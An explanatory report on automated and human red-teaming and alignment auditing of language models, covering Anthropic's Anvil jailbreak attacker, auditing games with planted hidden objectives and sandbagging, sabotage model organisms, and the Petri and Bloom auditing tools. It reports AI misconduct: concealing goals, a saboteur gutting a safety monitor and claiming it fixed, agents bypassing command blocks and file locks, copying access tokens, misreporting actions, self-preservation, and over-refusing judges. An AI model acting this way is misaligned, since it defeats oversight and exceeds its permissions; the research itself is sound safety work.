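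In November the company published the system under the name Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the details. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions at once, each of which adapts its requests to the target's replies. This gives it an advantage in numbers that the 2025 search program lacked. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

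Anvil and the bounty hunters may not have had the same information. Anvil has a tool for examining the classifier's scores, which Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked. If the bounty hunters could see only whether a message had been blocked, then only Anvil could tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In the cybersecurity tests, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks, while the older system completed 75 on a similar budget. The extra tools probably account for part of that difference.

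A strict definition of success also affected the comparison with cybersecurity experts. The experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these after reviewing the records, because the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations under the strict rule, each within three and a half hours. The rule makes sense for measuring the protected model's safeguards, but a real criminal could use a second model.

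In a third test, the attackers tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, and human experts needed about 102,200. 智东西 used the resulting ratio of 235 to 1 in its headline, but the ratio rests on only one success per side. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious. More broadly, Anvil found leaks on many more tasks with the same number of requests.

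This third test also allows a rough comparison between results against known attacks and results against real users. After Anthropic improved its safeguards, the share of replayed attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Among real requests to Claude Opus 5, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell only from 18.6% to 8.1%. For Claude Fable 5.1 it fell from 33.8% to zero. Success may be defined differently for the replays and the real requests, and 智东西 relays Anthropic's warning that other improvements contributed to the decline. Even so, the 0.4% would have been a poor guide to how often users of Opus 5 could still extract reasoning.

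### Attacks that still need people

Anthropic also compared the kinds of attack that Anvil and the bounty hunters had used. Claude sorted samples from both into 54 types of strategy, of which 30 were shared, 18 appeared only among the bounty hunters' attacks, and 6 appeared only among Anvil's. The bounty hunters therefore used a wider range of strategies, but Anvil was usually better at using the shared ones, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30.

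The 18 human attack types were less effective than Anvil's 6, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65. They could still be useful, because Anvil could refine a bounty hunter's weak attack into a strong one, and researchers can already give Anvil strategies to start from. But someone has to supply the strategies that Anvil would not generate on its own.

Neither company has published a list of attacks that it reserves for people. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and outside red-teaming, and still calls human work critical for finding vulnerabilities before release. The limits of GPT-Red's training suggest some of what is left for people to find. OpenAI trained it to cause failures that the company had already defined, mostly by hijacking an agent. That training did not direct it to look for faults like GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice, which testers noticed before anyone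 had written a test for it.

The comparison with people also leaves out attacks that unfold over several exchanges. Gray Swan's contest limited each attack to a single turn of the agent's work, and Dziemian and colleagues name longer attacks as a subject for future contests. They also asked developers to switch off separate filters, so the contest tested the models without some of the protections that a finished product might have.

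Outsiders can't easily replace human testers with a system like Anvil. When Anthropic left the normal safeguards on for Anvil's attacker, a Claude model, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. A small company that wants to test its own agent may therefore need to hire people. Anthropic itself still pays people to attack agents. In October 2026, the same month it said its automated system was better than its bug bounty, it co-sponsored Gray Swan's new prizes.

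## Models with a planted flaw: human teams and auditing agents

GPT-Red and Anvil looked for failures that their developers had already defined. It is harder to grade an auditor who has to find out what is wrong with a model, because nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has, so nobody can count the ones the auditor missed. Researchers get round this by planting a flaw themselves and measuring how often auditors find it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study, and the test an "auditing game".

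### Four human teams and one hidden aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with four teams of researchers. The planted flaw concerned reward models, programs that imitate human raters and score a chatbot's replies during training. Like the curiosity-driven toxicity attacker, a chatbot in training may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

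The organisers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The organisers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents described them as earning high scores from reward models, so the organisers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

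The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three of the four teams could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with the data answered correctly.

Auditors who chatted with the model found oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model explained them only vaguely. Some auditors wrote the opening of a reply as a private note and let the model continue. The model sometimes added that it was taking care not to mention reward models. The teams' breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the mistakes, which let them read the full list or ask the model for it.

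One researcher on the best team found these documents in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to become active for a particular subject. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to the documents.

Anthropic found the documents equally well by searching the training data for passages close in meaning to the same sentence, so finding them did not require looking inside the model. The features were more useful for explaining a symptom, such as the chocolate omelette. A search based on the recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active as the model wrote it included some about reward-model mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

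One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need training data, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams all solved the game through the data, which is stronger evidence. The data also made the game easier than most real audits, because a flaw that arises naturally rarely comes with a small set of documents explaining it.

### Agents investigate the same model

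People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built three agents and tested each on models with planted flaws.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Looks for an unknown flaw by chatting, searching training data and examining internals | Solved the human teams' game in 13% of single runs and 42% of pooled ones |
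| Evaluation builder | Writes, runs and analyses a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes | Distinguished flawed from normal models in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for unspecified faults | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, with people reviewing the transcripts |

The investigator often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would do as well if someone always recognised a correct answer. The parallel runs therefore probably made the same mistakes, or the combining agent sometimes passed over the right answer.

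The three human teams with training data all succeeded, while the pooled agents succeeded 42% of the time. An auditor with the agents' success rate would succeed three times in a row about 7% of the time, so the teams were probably better, though three successes are too few to be sure. The agents had the same kinds of access as the best-equipped teams. Their developers had also used this game to improve them, which may have inflated their score.

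Repeated runs are most useful for comparing tools, because researchers can remove a tool and see how the success rate changes. Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to success. They caution that agents also fail in ways people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person.

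Later work reduced the need for the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Agents that could read these descriptions found the cause of the reward-model flaw more often than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without the training data. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes.

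Auditors have had less success without access to a model's training data or internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with five models, some of which had learned to hide their abilities. Auditors who could only send messages and read the replies could not identify which models these were.

### Fifty-six flawed models

A single flawed model can't show how well an auditor would do on others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* from versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted flaws. The flaws ranged from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each flaw in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train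 the model not to reveal the flaw, which gave four versions of each flaw and 56 models in all. Before the training to hide flaws, the document-trained models revealed theirs in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted flaw. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses and every model had a planted flaw, so the test measures how often the agent misses a flaw but not how often it would report one in a model that had none.

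| What the agent had in addition to chat | Planted flaw found |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an AI auditor that grew out of the red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
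| A version of the target with its internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% is an average across two kinds of model. With this tool, the agent found about 85% of the flaws in document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% for the others. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw tends to produce similar documents when it continues an unfinished text. Few natural flaws come from such training, so the 31% may be a better guide to real audits. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method of concealment, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

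Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on the rest they made little difference or lowered it on average. In one of the paper's case studies, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. However, that model was one of 12 the researchers had used to tune their tools, and two of the helper-model tools reached 15 of 16 on it.

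### Useful tools that don't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge was told the planted flaw and decided whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the judge only has to recognise evidence for a flaw it already knows, while the agent has to think of the right explanation among many. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

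Agents also often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue a text, it never did. Without a helper model, the three techniques at the top of the table had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The helper improved the results by trying each technique on up to 100 inputs at a time.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents with Petri's transcripts found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents with the transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and often used those questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve chances for serious sabotage, which had little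 to do with many of the planted flaws.

All these results come from agents, and from a fairly small model. An experienced person might make better use of the same evidence. This happened in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does similar work on Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

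The agent's scores and summary report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged it in the individual transcripts, but their average scores didn't set them apart because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

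These saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the game shows only that such an audit can catch open sabotage. Unlike AuditBench, the game included models that were not saboteurs. The researcher judged each of these less than 50% likely to be a saboteur, but he found some warning signs that a real audit would have had to follow up.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these games is that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Researchers typically plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on narrow material, which can leave a conspicuous trace in the model's internals. But planted flaws may also be unusually hard to find, because researchers often train the model to conceal them, whereas a flaw that arises naturally, such as flattery, may be obvious.

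The same planted flaw can be harder to find in one model than in another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the original documents to give Llama 3.3 70B the aim of pleasing reward models. When the original Claude model was asked to continue a text about "the assistant", it revealed something about the flaw in 11.4% of samples. This almost never worked with the Llama version.

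In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from the training method.

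One tool, an "activation oracle", is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's replies. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. This supports the suspicion that the usual planted flaws are too easy for such tools to find. The study does not show whether the same holds for large models, dangerous flaws or auditors who can question the model.

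Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. This guards against choosing a tool that works only on one kind of planted flaw. But it can't give a success rate for real models, because nobody knows which training method most closely resembles how natural flaws arise. Their rankings of the training methods often changed from one quirk to another.

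Another reply is to check the planted-flaw models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose measuring whether the model shows the flaw, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. In models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning, these measurements tracked how well an investigator agent recovered the bias. Such checks can expose a clumsily planted flaw, but a model that passes them may still differ from one whose bias arose by accident.

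Researchers can also test auditing tools on faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and then edits the prompts to find the cause. Other agents had to predict the effects of these edits, and according to Anthropic, those with tools for reading internal activity did no better than those that only read the transcripts. This is a reason for caution about relying on results from planted flaws, although predicting an edit's effect is a different task from discovering an unknown fault.

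In at least one case, reading a model's internals helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbal descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers already knew the symptom, so the tool helped them explain the fault rather than discover it. An outside auditor with only a chat window could have reported the Russian replies but not found the faulty examples.

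## Petri: an AI auditor used before model releases

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, grew out of the company's red-teaming agent. It audits ordinary models instead of ones with planted flaws. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

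### From one paragraph to a score

Suppose the bookshop owner wants to know whether her chatbot flatters customers. She writes a seed instruction in which a customer has finished his first detective novel, is thinking of quitting his job to write full time, and shows the chatbot a weak opening chapter.

The auditor invents everything else. It gives the customer a name and a job, writes the bad chapter and drafts the chatbot's system prompt. It can also make up tools, so if the chatbot searches the shop's sales records, the auditor writes the figures it gets back.

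At first the chatbot replies that the chapter is slow and that the customer should keep his job. The auditor rolls the conversation back to an earlier message and this time has the customer mention that his late mother loved the chapter. The chatbot then says the chapter is ready for a publisher.

A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery and awareness of being tested. The judge cites particular messages to justify each score, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool. A 7 for flattery would show that the auditor had found a way to bring it out, but not how many customers the chatbot will flatter.

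With Petri, a researcher can test an idea by writing a paragraph and reading the results, while testing the same idea by hand could mean building a fake company with its emails, documents and software. A full audit with all of the more than 170 built-in seeds typically takes a few hours.

### Whistleblowing over clean water

In Petri's pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The audits drew out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, among other faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored above 0.4. Anthropic developed both Petri and Sonnet 4.5, and it acknowledged that the comparison was complicated by Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested.

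One group of audits made the target model an agent at a fictional company, gave it a routine task such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to report the company. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time, and found that models tried to report much less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act.

In some versions the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, but models sometimes tried to report it anyway. The judge read these transcripts correctly, and the false alarms came from the target models. Someone who saw only a whistleblowing score might have concluded that the models were acting to prevent harm, but Anthropic suspects that they were partly following a familiar story pattern.

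### Version 2.0 and the missed temptations

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Some of the new seeds involve collusion between AI agents, and others involve private information that could clear someone of blame. Adding seeds changes the scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose only ten seeds can draw out a certain fault, and a model shows it fully on all ten. Its average score for that fault is 0.09 with 111 seeds and 0.055 with 181. Anthropic therefore advises users to compare models with each other and not to read much into the absolute numbers.

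The other main change was a set of measures against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Some clues come from the invented environment, such as a user who talks implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results. Others come from the task itself. A model suddenly given great power over a company and a secret worth exposing may well suspect a test, but the researchers can't remove these without removing what they want to test.

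Petri 2.0 reduces the first kind of clue in two ways. A classifier checks what the auditor writes before the target sees it, and sends the text back for a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. The researchers also edited the seeds by hand, adding names and places and deleting statements that nobody was watching. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edited seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion to fall as well but had no firm evidence of how much.

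With both measures in place, several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and were surrounded by a lot of mundane material. The drop was therefore not clear evidence of better behaviour.

Reading the transcripts also helped explain a high score. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, and in the transcripts it repeatedly acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done.

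### A new owner and more settings

Anthropic announced on 7 May 2026 that it was transferring Petri to Meridian Labs, according to the website Signal and Syntax. Anthropic wanted outsiders to see the results as neutral, which was hard while one of the competing developers owned the test. Version 3.0 separated the auditor's software from the target's so that users could alter either one. It also came with an add-on called *Dish*, which runs audits inside real coding tools such as Claude Code, so the target receives the tool's actual system prompt and commands instead of the auditor's imitations.

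Two groups that report a Petri audit may have run quite different tests. In the current version, the realism check is off by default. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment after training, used 101 of the 173 seeds and 8 of the 38 dimensions, because other dimensions measure traits such as how funny a model is. This was sensible, but the average can't be compared with one from the full set.

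### Bloom measures one behaviour

Petri covers many behaviours with a few scenarios each, while Bloom, which Anthropic released later in 2025, generates many scenarios for one behaviour. If the bookshop owner had found flattery with Petri, she could describe it to Bloom and add an example transcript. One model would work out what to measure, a second would invent perhaps 100 situations, a third would play the customers, and a judge would score each conversation. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

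Anthropic measured four behaviours in 16 models, with 100 conversations per behaviour and three repetitions. The self-preservation rate was 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are easier to interpret than an average over unrelated scenarios, though they still come from situations a model invented to provoke the behaviour.

Bloom writes new scenarios for every run, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. Anthropic asks users to publish the configuration file with any result, since changing the examples or conversation length changes the rates. The ranking of models was more stable than the rates in the case that Anthropic examined, a test of whether models favour themselves when they judge several candidates. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias in this test when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often identified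 the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

To check Bloom, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the habits. The tenth was self-promotion, and a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

### What the audits caught and what people caught

No published study appears to have given people and Petri the same ordinary model, with equal time and access, and compared the faults they found. The games with planted flaws come closest. For ordinary models, the best evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, but in the tests these describe, people and software mostly had different jobs.

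For one of Anthropic's June 2026 system cards, for example, outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty tested resistance to prompt injection, while the automated audit tested whether the model cooperated with misuse, refused needlessly or misled the user. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview included the audit alongside reports from pilot use and outside tests by Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine. According to *Petri*, an online summary of that card, Anthropic's main audit is a larger internal one, and the company uses the public Petri tool to compare its models with other developers'.

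The two kinds of test can give different results. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly regressed on the automated audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, though it was the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Both results may be right, because the audit measures the model's own conduct and the benchmark measures its resistance to someone else's instructions. Similarly, the card for Mythos 5.2 includes a report from the outside evaluator METR (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contents), but that report covers the model's capabilities, so it can't be used to check an audit of the model's tendencies.

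Some of the most telling faults appeared during developers' internal use of their models rather than in red-teaming or staged audits. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI found cases of this kind by monitoring large amounts of their own internal use. In one, Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by giving the command another name. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Monitoring found these cases without anyone having to imagine them in advance, but outside auditors can't see this internal traffic.

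### Agreement between judges and people

To check Bloom's judge, Anthropic compared the scores of 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human ranking best, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.47 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.23. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92.

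Opus 4.1 was then the evaluator for the comparison of 16 models, in which recent Claude models did very well. Its agreement with people is a good reason to choose it, but it could still be biased towards Claude models. For the comparisons in version 2.0, Petri's developers used two auditors and averaged the scores of three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which makes such a bias less of a worry.

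Narrower questions are easier to check. Lim and Neo had a person label 30 audits without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person could decide 28 and agreed with the judge on 25 of those. All three disagreements concerned agents that had edited comments or notes when the user had only asked a question. The written rule counted any edit, but the person had assumed that only changes to working code mattered. The judge had applied the rule correctly, though a user might agree with the person about what should count.

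### Three checks for a score without an answer key

A health agency that wants to compare two chatbots may have no labelled test in its language. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for this situation and applies them to *SimpleAudit*, a Norwegian tool from Simula. Like Petri, SimpleAudit has an auditor, a target and a judge, but it keeps the scenarios and settings fixed.

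The researchers first checked whether the tool separates safe models from unsafe ones by comparing ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been disabled. When one run was drawn from each group, the ordinary model got the better score 89% to 100% of the time with the more capable auditors and judges. The test is necessary but easy, because competing products usually differ much less than a model and its altered copy.

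The second check is whether scores vary mainly because of the target. The target came to 0.52 on a measure of how much each factor explains after accounting for the others, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The judge matters less when comparing two models, because a harsh judge lowers both scores. The auditor's influence doesn't cancel out this way, because a weak auditor puts too little pressure on the target and a very strong one makes every model fail. When every model fails, the differences between them are hidden, so the best auditor for finding faults may be a poor choice for ranking models.

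The third check is whether the score stabilizes when the audit is repeated. A single run of a safe model was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are stable to within about a point, but the nine runs were among the ten they were compared with, so the two averages had to be close. If the runs are independent, the 8.3-point difference for a single run implies that a ten-run average is typically nearly 3 points from the long-run value. Ten runs are still enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but a gap of 5 should be interpreted more cautiously.

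Petri's "concerning" dimension also passed the checks, separating the safe and unsafe models more than 99% of the time. Other dimensions failed, some because they measure traits unrelated to safety. Passing doesn't establish that a score predicts safety in real use. Gautam and colleagues leave that to people who know the field, who must judge whether the scenarios represent the right concerns.

### A paragraph that changes the result

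Even with the same auditor and target, the score can depend on the background material the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible programming tasks. They ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of two auditors, two targets and several kinds of background material.

With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, supplying a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 on one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 on the other, on a scale from 1 to 10. Supplying transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised the scores for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the auditors received only the summary of a research paper about cheating on such tasks, so it probably didn't come mainly from learning the target's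 weaknesses.

The fall is harder to interpret. The codebase made the Grok auditor's scenarios more realistic, so perhaps the targets cheat less in realistic work. Or the auditor may have been less free to construct a tempting situation with real code to follow. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, an earlier study by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the auditor had such material. The effect evidently varies between models. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on flattery or harmful compliance.

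Their three judges agreed moderately well on the behaviour scores (0.63 to 0.75, corrected for chance). The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused too often. Auditors can refuse too, as Dreadnode's agent did. In the tests of harmful compliance, the provider blocked requests from the GPT-5.6 Sol auditor as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had a codebase, so the researchers left that auditor out of the analysis. Song and Qi (2026) warn in *ANCHOR* that existing auditors may refuse to act as malicious users in the most dangerous scenarios, which would make the targets look safer than they are.

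### Settings that look staged

To measure how realistic an audit looks, Kissane and colleagues showed a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for the real transcript. A rate near 50% would mean the judge was guessing. Standard Petri audits that tested for cheating on code had a win rate of 4.6%. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%.

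Real materials made little difference in a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learned that it faced a shutdown and could prevent it. The rate stayed near zero with real materials alone, rose to 15.0% when the researchers rewrote the seed, and reached 19.3% with both changes. The subject itself revealed that the scenario was a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. An auditor of serious misconduct may therefore never be able to make the setting look ordinary.

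Dish has had mixed results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared it with standard Petri on recreations of harmless tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the target. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge picked the Dish version as more realistic 59.2% of the time. Against real transcripts, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 16% with one auditor but lowered it from 15% to 10% with another.

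Evaluation awareness has increased in Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from the company's system card, where an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looked for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The investigator found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

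The card gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit understates the faults users will meet if awareness mostly made the model more cautious, but overstates them if the model sometimes misbehaved because it thought nothing was real. cheema argues that without this information readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

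A model's statements that it suspects a test are an imperfect substitute for these internal signs. Claude Mythos Preview made such comments about 30% more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and changes in their wording than to a large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

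### Starting from real work

Continuation audits, which Lim and Neo introduced in November 2026, start from real sessions instead of invented ones. Lim and Neo took 100 sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor continue it as the user for up to three exchanges. The judge read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

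A judge picked these audits as the real transcript in 42% of comparisons and the original sessions in 43%, so the audits looked about as genuine as the sessions they came from. It picked Petri audits that the same auditor model built from scratch in 29%. The targets' responses included uncertain suspicions in 5 of 900 audits, compared with 1 in 100 untouched sessions.

The audits tested whether three models would exceed what the user had asked for.

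| Situation | What counted as a fault | Share of audits with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files anyway | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| A file that the agent needs to edit is locked | Getting round the lock | 87–94% |
| The file is locked and a written rule forbids changing it | Getting round the lock | 0% for two models, 13% for Kimi K3 |

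The last two rows show why a single seed can mislead. An agent may unlock a file in an attempt to fix a mistake, and two of the models stopped once the rule was explicit. Kimi K3 sometimes acknowledged the rule and still looked for a way around it. Its developer, Moonshot, had already reported that the model could be too proactive, and the audit supports that observation.

The realism figures come from only ten of the sessions, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that also played the auditor. Kissane and colleagues had found that judges differ greatly in how well they detect tests, so a stronger model might still notice where the first part of the session joins the rest. The 5 suspicions in 900 audits can't be compared with the 43% for Mythos 5.2, because Lim and Neo searched only what the models wrote. The targets may also have noticed that a different model had written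 the first part of the session.

Lim and Neo also found that some agents never came across the colleague's login, because the auditor had taken care not to draw attention to it. As with the buried temptations in Petri 2.0, these agents' transcripts look clean even though the agents were never tested.

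## Languages and cultures missing from the test list

A model can also look safe because the test list omits a harm. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the usual lists leave out whole languages and cultures, and that automated attackers cannot supply them. He thinks some readers were wrong to conclude, from studies comparing people with programs, that human testers were becoming dispensable. He does accept that automation wins on benchmarks such as Crucible and AIRTBench, which is more than those results establish.

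### The list, its authors and a faster search

Gaikwad argues that the people who write a benchmark decide which harms, attacks and settings to test, and that at present their choices mostly reflect the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. The resulting test rarely reveals a harm that they left off the list. Automation searches for the listed harms more thoroughly but doesn't change the list. Gaikwad thinks people usually need to be familiar with a place where a kind of harm occurs to notice that it is missing.

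He cites precedents from cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedure. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

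These cases show that a sound test can miss a lot, but they support the claim about automation less strongly. The cryptographers' programs had no information about bank clerks, whereas a language model has learned from text about many places. Anderson's missing evaluators were also engineers, so an outsider's profession may matter as much as their country.

Gaikwad proposes separate measures of how efficiently an attacker searches a stated threat model and how quickly testers identify kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. He grants that it helps if developers add harms to the list as users report them, but incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people outside the English-speaking world.

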